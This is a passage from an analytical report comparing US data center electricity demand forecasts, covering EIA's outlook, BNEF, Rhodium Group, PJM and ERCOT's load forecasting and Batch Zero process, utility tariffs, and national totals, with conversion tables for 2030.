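EIA's case descriptions also list servers' annual energy consumption in 2050 as 800 TWh in the baseline and 1,440 TWh in the high case. These figures are more than 75% above the outlook's results of 446 and 818 TWh. EIA's documents do not explain the conflict, but the growth factors listed beside the larger figures suggest a cause. Those factors put 2050 consumption at 8.5 times its 2018 level in the baseline and 15.7 times in the high case.

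Dividing 800 and 1,440 by those factors gives a 2018 level of 92 to 94 TWh, while dividing 446 and 818 by them gives about 52 TWh in both cases. The close match suggests that EIA calculated the growth factors from one estimate of server energy use, then applied them to a much lower starting figure in the commercial buildings model, which would partly explain why the outlook's server totals are low.

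EIA's estimate for 2025 also looks low. It puts servers at 7% of commercial electricity consumption that year, or about 105 TWh. In Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030, data centers use 1.53 times as much electricity as their servers. Applying that ratio to 105 TWh gives about 160 TWh for whole data centers in 2025, which is less than Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 and far below the 248 TWh implied by BNEF's figures.

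The number of servers is also hard to reconcile. Dividing consumption by the number of servers gives slightly less electricity per server in the high case than in the baseline, even though the high case has twice the share of AI servers and each of them draws more power. The comparisons below use 446 and 818 TWh because they are the outlook's published totals.

### Server use in 2030 and 2035

The year-by-year values are in the spreadsheets that accompany the outlook. EIA's written reports give server totals only for 2050, but those totals and the 2025 share are enough for a rough estimate of the years between. The lower estimates in the table are based on consumption growing by the same percentage every year, and the higher ones on it growing by the same number of terawatt-hours every year.

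| Server consumption | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Baseline | about 105 TWh | 140–175 TWh | 185–240 TWh | 446 TWh |
| High Electricity Demand | about 105 TWh | 160–250 TWh | 240–390 TWh | 818 TWh |

The baseline could exceed its higher estimates because its assumptions favor faster growth before 2040 than after. It should still be below 446 TWh in 2035, since EIA expects the growing number of servers to keep raising consumption after 2040.

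### Comparing EIA's 2050 figures with BNEF's 2035 forecast

BNEF's 20% share for 2035, or roughly 990 to 1,140 TWh, is more than EIA's highest figure for 2050, but EIA's figure covers only servers and BNEF's covers whole data centers.

EIA provides some of the data needed to adjust for cooling. In 2050, cooling uses 84 TWh more in the high case than in the baseline and servers use 372 TWh more, or about 0.23 TWh of added cooling for each added TWh of server use. The table shows the result of applying this ratio to all server use, and the result of using Berkeley Lab's ratio, which also covers storage, networking and electrical losses.

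| Data center consumption in 2050 | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |
| Servers and cooling, using EIA's figures | about 550 TWh | about 1,000 TWh |
| Whole data centers, using Berkeley Lab's ratio | about 680 TWh | about 1,250 TWh |

After the adjustment, EIA's high case reaches a level similar to BNEF's forecast, but about 15 years later. The baseline's adjusted total for 2050 is close to the 540 to 620 TWh that BNEF's base case implies for 2030. Even the highest server estimate for 2035, 390 TWh, would mean only about 600 TWh for whole data centers, or at most 60% of BNEF's figure.

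Data centers' share of national consumption shows a similar delay. In EIA's high case, total electricity use grows by an average of 1.6% a year, which would bring it to about 6,240 TWh in 2050. Data centers using 1,000 to 1,250 TWh would account for 16% to 20% of that. Across the outlook's cases, servers and electric vehicles together make up only 10% to 25% of total demand in 2050.

EIA describes its results as what could happen under particular assumptions, and says that the baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases". This comparison therefore does not mean that EIA expects data centers to grow more slowly than BNEF does. EIA called the baseline the Reference case until this year. It changed the name, but not the method, because readers often took that case to be its preferred or most likely one. EIA does not state a probability for the high case either. That case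 shows what would happen if growth in AI servers stayed exponential until 2050, and is not an upper limit on the electricity data centers could use.

### Past projections of electricity demand

EIA regularly compares its old projections with what happened. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) found that past editions of the Outlook had overestimated total energy consumption, which has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. One reason is that the Reference case assumes no new laws, and later laws and standards made buildings, appliances and vehicles more efficient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the economy also grew more slowly than EIA had assumed, and the pandemic later reduced demand.

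The retrospective is less informative about electricity. It plots past projections of electricity sales against actual sales, but the text does not give their average error. Earlier retrospectives focused on tables of percentage errors, but EIA replaced these with charts and a data file in this edition. The result for total energy cannot be used for electricity, because total energy includes gasoline, heating fuel and other uses with different trends.

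Electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), so any projection that assumed steady growth over those years was too high. Demand then grew by about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, which makes past overestimates weak evidence that the latest projections are too high. EIA has recently raised its own outlook. *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*, by the energy consultancy Synapse Energy, found that projected total generation was much higher in the 2025 and 2026 editions of EIA's Annual Energy Outlook than in the previous edition, from 2023.

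### Whether near-term growth leaves room for BNEF's forecast

EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* extends only to the end of the following year. Its forecasts of total US electricity consumption have changed during 2026 as follows.

| Edition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4,195 TWh | 4,268 TWh | 4,372 TWh | 89 TWh |
| July | 4,195 TWh | 4,269 TWh | 4,399 TWh | 102 TWh |
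| September | 4,195 TWh | 4,270 TWh | 4,349 TWh | 77 TWh |
| October | 4,195 TWh | about 4,287 TWh | about 4,356 TWh | about 80 TWh |

Reuters reported the February and July figures. The October figures come from applying growth rates of 2.2% for 2026 and 1.6% for 2027 to the 2025 total. Those rates are from *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), by the energy research company Enerdata.

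Between July and September, EIA cut its 2027 forecast by 50 TWh. The September edition mentioned a pause in connecting new data centers to the Texas grid, which may have contributed. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) has economic growth rising from 2.1% in 2026 to 2.6% in 2027, so the slower growth in power demand it forecasts for 2027 does not come from a weaker economy.

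A later figure for 2026 is close to the October forecast. EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026) reported on December 2 that EIA expected the power sector to generate about 4,390 TWh in 2026. Subtracting line losses and adding the electricity businesses generate for themselves gives consumption of about 4,300 TWh.

The table below applies BNEF's shares of 5.9%, 12% and 20% to national consumption, assuming consumption keeps growing by 80 TWh a year. The aim is to check whether BNEF's forecast is consistent with that growth.

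| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National consumption | 4,195 TWh | 4,595 TWh | 4,995 TWh |
| Data centers, at BNEF's shares | 248 TWh | 551 TWh | 999 TWh |
| Everyone else | 3,947 TWh | 4,044 TWh | 3,996 TWh |

At this pace, national consumption would grow enough to accommodate BNEF's forecast until 2030. Data centers would take about 61 of the 80 TWh added each year, leaving enough for everyone else's consumption to grow by 0.5% a year. After 2030, data centers would add about 90 TWh each year, more than the total national increase, so everyone else's consumption would have to fall. That is unlikely if more people drive electric vehicles and factories use more electricity. BNEF's 20% share in 2035 therefore probably requires national consumption to grow faster than the rate EIA expects for the next two years.

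EIA's forecast for commercial customers, a category that includes most data centers, is a stricter test of BNEF's forecast through 2027. Enerdata reports that EIA expects commercial consumption to rise by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, or about 99 TWh over the two years. On BNEF's path from 248 TWh in 2025 to 551 TWh in 2030, data centers would add about 93 TWh by 2027 if they grew by the same percentage each year. They would then account for nearly all the growth EIA expects in commercial consumption. Both forecasts could still be right if other businesses' consumption barely changed, or if many new data centers generated their own electricity, which would not count as sales to commercial customers.

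In March, EIA also modeled faster demand growth than it had forecast in February. It raised the growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with many data center projects and by one percentage point elsewhere. It left the number of power plants unchanged because developers could not finish more in time. By 2027, gas and coal plants would generate about 125 TWh more a year than in the February forecast.

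EIA concluded that most regions could handle the extra demand. The exception was Texas, where the average wholesale price in 2027 would be 79% higher than in the February forecast because the state's grid has few connections to its neighbors. In the other major markets, prices would rise from $48 per megawatt-hour by an average of about $2. The result suggests that existing power plants could meet faster demand growth for a year or two, at least outside Texas. But EIA's October forecast for 2027 is slightly lower than the February one, so the agency's expectations have not moved toward this scenario.

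### Rhodium Group's two growth rates

In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (April 2026), Carter, King and colleagues examined what faster data center growth would mean for the US power system. They work at Rhodium Group, which studies energy and climate policy. Their baseline comes from the firm's September 2025 outlook, in which data center demand nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030 and more than triples by 2040. The second scenario raises the annual growth rate by 30% through 2030 and by 25% through 2035. These are relative increases, so raising 10% annual growth by 30% gives 13%, not 40%.

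Rhodium gives data center demand as a share of US electricity generation, which was 4,430 TWh in 2025 according to Enerdata. The table converts these shares to approximate terawatt-hours, assuming that total generation in the baseline grows 1.7% a year and that other customers use the same amount of electricity in both scenarios.

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium baseline | 10%, about 480 TWh | 12%, about 630 TWh |
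| Rhodium high growth | 14%, about 710 TWh | 18%, about 1,010 TWh |
| BNEF base case | 12%, 540–620 TWh | 20%, 990–1,140 TWh |

BNEF's forecast is between Rhodium's two scenarios in 2030 and close to the higher one in 2035. The gap between 18% and 20% may be mostly due to different definitions. Generation exceeds consumption by about 5%, so 18% of generation is about 19% of consumption.

Rhodium chose these growth rates as inputs to its model. Carter and colleagues describe the baseline as a middle-of-the-road estimate and say they added the faster scenario because recent forecasts had exceeded the highest ones from a year earlier. Their chart compares both scenarios with forecasts from others, including BNEF, EPRI and Berkeley Lab. The similarity between Rhodium's high scenario and BNEF's base case is therefore not independent support for BNEF's forecast.

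The stated growth rates also don't fully explain the published shares. If baseline demand doubled between 2024 and 2030, a 30% higher growth rate would raise 2030 demand by about 21%. But an increase from 10% to 14% of generation requires at least a third more demand, even after allowing for rounding. Rhodium may have started the faster scenario from a higher estimate of current demand. The shares are a better guide to that scenario than the stated growth rate.

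The model calculates how the power system would respond to data center demand. Carter and colleagues ran both levels of demand under three sets of assumptions about fuel prices and the cost of clean energy. Through 2030, faster data center growth leads to few additional power plants, because developers face long waits for grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines. Instead, existing gas and coal plants run more often and supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity.

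By 2035, developers have had time to build more capacity. Most of the new capacity is solar and wind if clean energy is cheap and fossil fuels are expensive, and gas if the reverse is true. Greenhouse gas emissions from power plants are 6% to 13% higher in 2035 than with baseline data center demand, but still 6% to 22% below their 2024 level.

The faster scenario raises the total cost of running the power system in 2035 by 13% to 15%. Data centers also buy more electricity, so the national average price per kilowatt-hour hardly changes, but Carter and colleagues estimate that residential rates would be about 2% higher and commercial rates about 3% lower. These estimates leave out recent proposals and pledges for data center companies to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need.

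Rhodium's results make BNEF's forecast for 2030 more plausible in one respect, because the modeled national generation is enough for data centers to use 14% of it. But the results do not address the limit on grid connections. A utility may be unable to deliver electricity to a particular site even if the country generates enough.

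## Forecasts by grid operators and utilities

Utilities and grid operators forecast demand by location because they have to decide where to build power plants and lines. They know which developers have asked for power, how much they asked for and at which site. But requesting power costs a developer far less than building a data center, so forecasters have to judge how much of the requested power customers will actually use.

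### From connection request to load forecast

Utilities forecast demand from homes and small businesses with well-established statistical methods. These don't work for large loads, because one campus can add more demand than thousands of ordinary customers. A utility therefore starts with its list of requests and adjusts each one. Wilson and colleagues list what it needs to estimate: whether the project will open, when it will open, how quickly its demand will rise, how much of the requested power it will use at its peak, and how steady that use will be. Apart from the opening date and the steadiness, these estimates combine as follows:

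forecast peak load = requested capacity × chance of opening × share of requested power used × share of ramp-up completed

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW. The utility thinks the project has a 50% chance of opening, expects it to use 70% of the requested power, and expects it to be halfway through its ramp-up in 2030. The utility would then add 175 MW to its 2030 forecast. A utility that counted the full request would add almost six times as much.

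Customers supply much of the data, and its quality varies. Utilities often weight requests by professional judgment or past experience. Georgia Power's model, for example, allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, abandon the project or use less power than planned.

The grid operator then combines the utilities' forecasts for its region. PJM reviews and reduces the utilities' figures before it publishes a forecast. In 2026, ERCOT published the utilities' figures first and asked its regulator for permission to reduce them.

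### How PJM vets utilities' submissions

*2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) describes how PJM prepares its yearly forecast. In July, PJM asks utilities to report large loads that its statistical model would miss. The utilities submit these reports by early September and present them to a committee of PJM's members. PJM publishes the forecast in January.

PJM applied several tests to the submissions for 2026:

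- It marked a project as "firm" only if it had an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. All others were "non-firm".
- It assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand.
- It assumed that a data center uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility could support another figure.
- It compared the total with national projections.

PJM requires firm commitments for projects in the near-term years of its forecast. In later years, it includes non-firm projects but reduces their forecast demand because they are less certain (PJM, 2026).

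These rules can make a project look much smaller in PJM's forecast than in a list of data centers. If a 1 GW campus opened in mid-2028 and its demand rose steadily for three years, PJM would count about 0.47 GW in mid-2030 and 0.7 GW from mid-2031. A forecaster measuring installed capacity might count the full 1 GW in both years.

PJM also has to avoid counting existing data centers twice. Its statistical model is fitted to past demand, which includes those data centers, so it would project their growth forward even before PJM added the utilities' figures. PJM therefore removes data centers from the historical data, forecasts the remaining demand, and adds back the total it has accepted for existing and new data centers. For example, if a utility zone had a 10 GW peak that included 2 GW of data centers, PJM would forecast the other 8 GW separately. If that 8 GW stayed level and PJM accepted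 a total of 5 GW of data centers for 2030, the forecast would be 13 GW.

The distinction between firm and non-firm projects affects customers' bills because only firm projects can influence PJM's capacity auction. In that auction, PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, and the load forecast helps determine how much capacity it buys. Wilson and colleagues report that the auction for 2025–26 cost consumers $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Utility Dive reports that in the January 2026 forecast, PJM cut expected peak load for 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced that year's projected shortfall in reserves to about 2.6 GW.

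PJM has also begun to compare its data center forecasts with actual demand. It will publish the comparison every May because people frequently ask how certain the large loads are (Boyd, 2026). Utilities supply the data on actual demand, and the earlier forecasts may include some customers other than data centers. The comparison covers forecasts made since 2023, so it can't yet test PJM's forecasts for the 2030s.

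### PJM's forecast compared with BNEF's

PJM expects its summer peak to rise from about 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036 and 253 GW in 2046. Its forecast for 2030 is about 181 GW, estimated by subtracting about 3 GW from the 183.9 GW that Wilson and colleagues report from PJM's 2025 forecast. The 3 GW is about midway between PJM's cuts to its forecasts for 2029 (4.6 GW) and 2031 (1.6 GW).

PJM's new forecast is lower than its previous one through 2032 and higher after that, by 18.6 GW in 2040, for example. PJM attributes the near-term cuts to its treatment of large loads and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. Utilities had asked PJM to add much more. In November 2025, Wilson and colleagues noted that the adjustments PJM was then evaluating could add as much as 27 GW to its 2030 forecast.

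Even after this vetting, PJM expects substantial data center growth. In its account of its 2025 planning work, PJM projects that data center demand will grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, while the forecast peak for the whole region rises by only about 27 GW. Either other customers' demand at the peak falls slightly, or the final forecast includes less than the full 30 GW.

BNEF's figures measure installed capacity, whereas PJM's measure demand. PJM assumes that demand equals 70% of capacity, so 30 GW of added demand would require about 43 GW of new capacity. That is 60% of the 71 GW that BNEF expects to be added nationally by 2030. PJM would then have about 59 GW of data centers, or half of BNEF's national total, up from about a third at the end of 2025. PJM's upper figure is therefore likely to be well above the growth in BNEF's base case for the region.

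BNEF has not published a 2030 capacity figure for PJM from its July edition. Utility Dive reported that the December 2025 edition forecast 31 GW of additional data center load in PJM over five years. But that edition forecast growth of only about 37 GW for the whole country through 2030, so 31 GW is more likely the total capacity BNEF expected in PJM. If that figure rose in line with BNEF's national forecast in July, it would now be about 47 GW, still well below 59 GW.

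BNEF expects data centers to use 34% of PJM's electricity in 2035. PJM forecasts total consumption of 1,438 TWh in 2036 and growth of 5.3% a year, which puts 2035 at about 1,365 TWh. Data centers' 34% of that would be 464 TWh, an average draw of 53 GW. At the 58% to 67% utilization that BNEF's national figures imply for 2035, the region would need 79 to 91 GW of installed capacity, or 41% to 47% of BNEF's 194 GW. BNEF may expect data centers to become more concentrated in PJM. It may also expect the region's total consumption to grow more slowly than PJM forecasts, in which case 34% would be fewer terawatt-hours.

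### ERCOT's queue and raw forecast

Texas has the country's largest gap between requested and expected demand. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott said ERCOT's queue of large loads was about 474 GW, with 90% of it from data centers. The grid's record peak demand is 91.1 GW, set on July 22, according to ERCOT (2026).

Much less load is running. By July, ERCOT had approved about 9.5 GW of large loads to start drawing power and had observed them using 4.4 GW, or 46%. The 4.4 GW is the sum of each customer's highest use during the month, and those peaks may have come at different times, so their combined draw was probably lower. BNEF estimates that ERCOT had 8.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025. The comparison is inexact because large loads include factories and exclude some smaller data centers, but it shows that demand can be far below capacity.

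ERCOT's forecast for 2026 to 2032 combines its own estimates of ordinary demand with large loads reported by the companies that own Texas power lines. Some of these loads have signed contracts. Others are included because a utility officer vouched for them in a letter, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). The forecast put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, according to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

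Data centers account for more than 235 GW of ERCOT's 2032 forecast, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* That is more than the 194 GW of data center capacity BNEF expects nationwide in 2035. When ERCOT published the forecast in April, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said it was higher than expected future growth.

The raw forecast for 2026 was 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected 90.5 to 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. The highest demand through the end of July was near the bottom of ERCOT's range and 21 GW below the raw forecast. An error that large in a forecast made only a few months earlier is a strong reason to reject the raw figures for later years, which depend even more on projects that have not started.

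### How Texas reduces the forecast

State rules let ERCOT ask the Public Utility Commission of Texas, its regulator, to adjust the forecast. ERCOT has to support the change with "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information", according to Texas Scorecard.

ERCOT offered the commission two methods in May. The first would take the data centers and similar loads that had told ERCOT in 2025 that they expected to start by March 1, 2026, calculate what fraction had done so, and apply that fraction to future projects. The second would use the results of Batch Zero, a new group study of connection requests. ERCOT recommended the second because the study leads to a plan for building power lines and because the industry had examined its criteria more closely. The commission agreed on June 18.

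The first method measures what customers actually did, but a success rate for projects due within about a year is a weak guide to early-stage proposals for 2032. Batch Zero measures how far each project has advanced. That is more useful for later years, but it can't show whether an advanced project will open on time or use all the power it requested.

ERCOT previously studied large projects one at a time. In Batch Zero, it studies requests of 75 MW or more together and sorts them into three classes (ERCOT 2026). "Base Load" projects are mature and fully studied, and they receive all the power they requested. "Studied Load" projects receive whatever ERCOT finds the grid can reliably supply. ERCOT defers "Excluded Load" projects to a later study.

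In June, ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify for the first two classes. By July 28, about 205 GW was eligible, according to ERCOT (2026).

| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Requested load |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, apparently as Base Load | not given | 65 GW |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible, share of request to be decided by the study | 127 | 114 GW |
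| Excluded, no model of how the site responds to grid disturbances | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The total is 498 GW, slightly more than the governor's figure. More than half of that total had not even completed the studies needed to enter the group.

The commission told ERCOT to base the reduced forecast on Base Load. Adding 65 GW to the record peak would give about 156 GW, or 181 GW if all the undecided projects also qualified. Both totals are rough, because ordinary demand will grow, some Base Load may already be running, and customers may not use all the power they are allowed.

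ERCOT had made a similar reduction the year before. RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported that the adjusted forecast showed demand growing by 60 GW by 2031. Added to the record demand at the time, that growth would bring the total to roughly 145 GW. Wilson and colleagues give 138.9 GW for 2030, based on ERCOT's filings. Until ERCOT publishes a new reduced forecast, these figures are a better comparison for BNEF's forecast than the 368 GW figure.

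### The August 2026 pause

ERCOT was due to tell utilities each project's class by August 7. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered it to verify data center projects before advancing them, and ERCOT withheld the classifications, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). This audit covers ownership, water use, tax incentives and whether a site will supply its own power. The governor's letter requires officials to deny a connection to any project that does not comply.

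The commission later let ERCOT continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). In September it was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (KWBU, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). Courtney Hjaltman, a state utility commissioner, said how long the audit took would depend on how quickly developers answered.

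The pause also delayed the reduced forecast, because it depends on the Batch Zero classes. A long audit could delay some projects, but it could also make the forecast more accurate by removing projects whose owners can't answer basic questions.

### BNEF's lower forecast for Texas

BNEF expects ERCOT to add about 8.25 GW of data center capacity through 2030, for a total of just over 17 GW, according to Utility Dive. The additional capacity would raise peak demand by about 6 GW at PJM's 70% assumption, or about 4 GW at the 46% that ERCOT observed in July.

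ERCOT's adjusted 2025 forecast has total peak demand growing by about 53 GW over the same period. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 7 GW of that to general industry, 8 GW to hydrogen production and 3 GW to oil and gas, which leaves about 35 GW for data centers and everything else. Even if data centers accounted for only half of that, ERCOT's reduced forecast would include about three times as much data center growth as BNEF's. That difference is much too large to come from units alone.

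BNEF's estimate may be low. It expects Texas to account for only 12% of national growth through 2030, although the state had 19% of national capacity at the end of 2025. BNEF says it could raise the Texas forecast significantly if Batch Zero proceeds as planned. However, more than 70% of the roughly 50 GW of Texas projects it tracks are still at an early stage. The pause has little direct effect on BNEF's 2030 total, because BNEF expected only about 1.2 GW to open between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

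In its analysis of the pause, BNEF estimates that 49.8 GW of projects are affected, about 20% of the US pipeline. The whole pipeline, whose size BNEF's July summary left out, is therefore about 250 GW. The growth in BNEF's base case would equal 28% of that pipeline by 2030 and 59% by 2035, though some of the later capacity will come from projects that developers have not yet announced.

### National totals

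Most large utilities and grid operators file their forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Wilson and colleagues added up the 2025 filings, included a later update for the central US, and found that the forecasters expected summer peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years. The equivalent total was 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. ERCOT and PJM together account for half of the 166 GW.

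Data centers make up about 90 GW of that growth. Wilson and colleagues consider 65 GW more realistic, based on market analysts' estimates. Besides TD Cowen's chip-based projection, they cite a database from the research firm Cleanview, which listed about 60 GW of data centers due to start operating before the end of the decade. They caution that the database may not include every project.

The US Department of Energy made a lower estimate in July 2025. It found that the country would need another 100 GW of capacity to meet peak demand by 2030, including 50 GW for data centers, Utility Dive reported.

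These figures appear to describe demand at the peak, while BNEF forecasts installed capacity. The table converts them using PJM's 70%.

| Estimate of data center growth to 2030 | As published | Installed capacity at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' forecasts, added up by Wilson and colleagues | about 90 GW | about 129 GW |
| Market analysts' view, according to Wilson and colleagues | about 65 GW | about 93 GW |
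| Department of Energy | 50 GW | about 71 GW |
| BNEF base case | 71 GW of installed capacity | 71 GW |

After conversion to capacity, the growth that utilities forecast is about 80% higher than BNEF's figure. But some utilities may count the full capacity that a customer requests instead of its expected use. If all of them did, their 90 GW would already be a capacity figure, and the gap would be 27%. The analysts' 65 GW is also uncertain because, as Wilson and colleagues note, market reports may not distinguish between a data center's demand in 2030 and its capacity in service. The match between BNEF and the Department of Energy depends entirely on the 70% assumption.

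The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also collects regional forecasts for its annual Long-Term Reliability Assessment, which examines whether each region will have enough power. In late 2024, NERC warned that PJM, ERCOT and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a large grid in the central US, faced an elevated risk of summer shortfalls. MISO's independent market monitor called the analysis flawed.

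NERC's totals draw on the utilities' forecasts, so an overestimate by one large grid operator can pass directly into the national assessment. For the 2026 assessment, ERCOT first submitted a placeholder that reused the large loads from its adjusted 2025 forecast, according to ERCOT (2026). It planned to replace the placeholder with the Batch Zero forecast in September, but the audit then delayed that forecast.

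Overstated data center demand in utilities' forecasts can also affect forecasts made by other methods. Berkeley Lab calculates data centers' share of US electricity demand in 2030 using a NERC forecast of about 5,500 TWh for total demand, close to the 5,591 TWh that Wilson and colleagues get from utilities' filings. If those forecasts overstate data center demand by 25 GW, at a load factor of 80%, the national total is about 175 TWh too high. Correcting it would raise data centers' share from 11.8% to about 12.2%.

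### Why utilities' forecasts may be too high

Duplicate requests can inflate the national total even when every utility is dealing with a real customer, because at most one utility will serve the project. If a developer files a 600 MW project with three utilities and each counts the full amount, the national total includes 1,800 MW. If each allows for a 50% chance that the project fails but not for the other two requests, the total still includes 900 MW. To correct for the duplication, each utility would have to know about the other requests and estimate its own chance of winning the project.

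Utilities rarely have that information, because developers keep their plans confidential. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to tell a utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state that could change or replace the one it is considering. The Compute Law Blog notes that customers can withhold or anonymize sensitive details. The law also does not require them to disclose duplicates filed in other states, such as Oklahoma or Ohio.

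Utilities also have a financial reason to forecast growth. State regulators generally allow them to earn a return on the money they invest in power plants and lines. If a utility spent $1 billion, half of it from shareholders, and regulators allowed a 10% return on that half, shareholders would earn about $50 million a year. A high load forecast makes such an investment easier to justify. PJM doesn't own power plants or lines, so it earns no such return, but its forecast begins with submissions from utilities that do.

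This incentive does not prove that utilities exaggerate. They also have a legitimate reason to plan for more demand than they consider most likely, because power shortages can cause blackouts. But customers may have to pay for plants and lines that nobody needs, so regulators have good reason to examine the forecasts closely.

The utilities' filings contain another sign of overestimation. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the forecast growth in energy and peak demand implies a load factor of 96%, but Dominion reported 82% for large data centers in Virginia in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. Some of the difference comes from other customers who will use more electricity outside peak hours, such as homes with electric heating. However, Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume unrealistic load factors of up to 100% for large loads. That would exaggerate annual consumption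 even if the peak forecast were right.

### Why utilities' forecasts may be too low

A forecast based on requests, like one based on announced projects, can overstate demand in the next few years and still miss data centers due in the 2030s. PJM requires firm commitments, which makes its near-term forecast more reliable but could exclude some projects that open quickly.

Utilities' recent underestimate of demand also gives some reason to take high forecasts seriously. In 2022, they expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but their 2025 forecasts put that growth at 25 GW. The 7 GW error is small compared with the 90 GW of data center growth they now expect, and data centers were only one of several causes of growth in that period. The error therefore doesn't show that their current forecasts are low.

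On-site generation creates a larger gap between utilities' forecasts and BNEF's. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western US, no longer includes new data centers in its forecast because it expects them to provide their own power. Wilson and colleagues cite data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that the 9% of planned data centers with on-site generation account for a third of planned capacity. BNEF counts such sites, and in its base case data centers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if grid connections do not speed up. If those sites later connect to the grid, utilities will have to serve demand that their current forecasts leave out.

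### Ohio Power's tariff

Ohio Power, which operates as AEP Ohio, has made it more expensive for data centers to request power. Its final data center tariff, which Ohio's regulator approved in July 2025, applies to new loads and expansions of more than 25 MW. Customers must meet credit standards or post collateral, and they pay for up to 85% of their contracted capacity even if they use less.

A customer with a contract for 1,000 MW could face a minimum bill for 850 MW, even if its data center drew only 500 MW. A developer that never finished the building could owe money for years. Minimum bills therefore make it expensive to reserve power for the same project in several places, or to reserve much more than a project needs.

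BloombergNEF reports that the tariff reduced the utility's demand pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The effect on national forecasts depends on what happened to the requests that left the pipeline.

| Reason the request disappeared | Effect on data centers built nationally |
|---|---|
| The developer had filed the same project elsewhere | None |
| The developer moved the project to another state | None, apart from possible delay |
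| The developer chose to generate its own power | None, but less demand on the grid |
| The developer requested less capacity for the same project | None if the original request was excessive |
| The developer abandoned the project | Fewer data centers, if the project would otherwise have opened |

BNEF's summary does not break down the 17 GW reduction by cause, so the full amount cannot be treated as canceled data centers or as proof that 57% of projects elsewhere are speculative. The reduction does show that developers were unwilling or unable to make a financial commitment to most of the capacity they had requested in Ohio.

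The remaining 13 GW would add about 9 GW to peak demand under PJM's 70% assumption, and less while the sites were filling up. Customers may also take longer to build than planned, despite the minimum bill.

If ERCOT's 474 GW of requests shrank by the same proportion, about 205 GW would remain, more than twice the grid's record peak. The amount eligible for Batch Zero happens to be the same, but ERCOT selected those projects by the studies they had completed, not by an Ohio-style minimum bill. One round of screening would therefore leave Texas with far more requests than BNEF or ERCOT expects to become demand by 2030.

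Other utilities have adopted or proposed similar terms. Indiana Michigan Power requires contracts of at least 12 years and a minimum bill of 80%. Dominion proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus, with some exemptions. As more utilities impose such terms, queues may shrink sharply even if the number of data centers under construction does not fall. Forecasts that already count only firm commitments, such as PJM's for the next few years, should change much less than forecasts that include requests that customers paid little to make.

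## Where the forecasts differ and why

Carter and colleagues found that the gap between the lowest and highest analyst estimates of data center demand in 2030 exceeds the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined. The estimates differ partly because they use different units and definitions, and partly because analysts disagree about how much companies will build.

The tables for 2030 and 2035 convert the main forecasts to the same units, using these assumptions:

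- If a forecaster gives terawatt-hours or a percentage, the conversion starts from that figure. It starts from gigawatts only when there is nothing else.
- Data centers average 60% utilization, unless the forecaster's own figures imply another rate.
- Consumption outside data centers grows by 1% a year, to 4,150 TWh in 2030 and 4,360 TWh in 2035. Each forecaster's national total is that amount plus its data centers.

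### Forecasts for 2030

A dagger (†) marks a converted or estimated figure. Blank cells mean that the published figure can't be converted.

| Forecast | What it counts | Published figure | TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF base case, July 2026 | Installed capacity, including on-site power | 118 GW, about 12% | 566† | 12% |
| BNEF AI chip scenario, July 2026 | The same, without growth in non-AI data centers | 42 GW above base case | at least 840† | at least 17%† |
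| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | All electricity used, without cryptocurrency | 649 TWh, 11.8% | 649 | 13.5%† |
| EPRI low, February 2026 | All electricity used, with cryptocurrency | 380 TWh, 9% | 380 | 8.4%† |
| EPRI medium, February 2026 | The same | 13% | 575–630† | 12–13%† |
| EPRI high, February 2026 | The same | 790 TWh, 17% | 790 | 16%† |
| 451 Research, 2025 | Data center power demand | 728 TWh | 728 | 15%† |
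| 451 Research, April 2026 | Grid power, with cryptocurrency | 183 GW | 1,000–1,150† | 19–22%† |
| McKinsey middle scenario, 2026 | Probably peak draw | 96 GW, about 700 TWh | 700 | 14%† |
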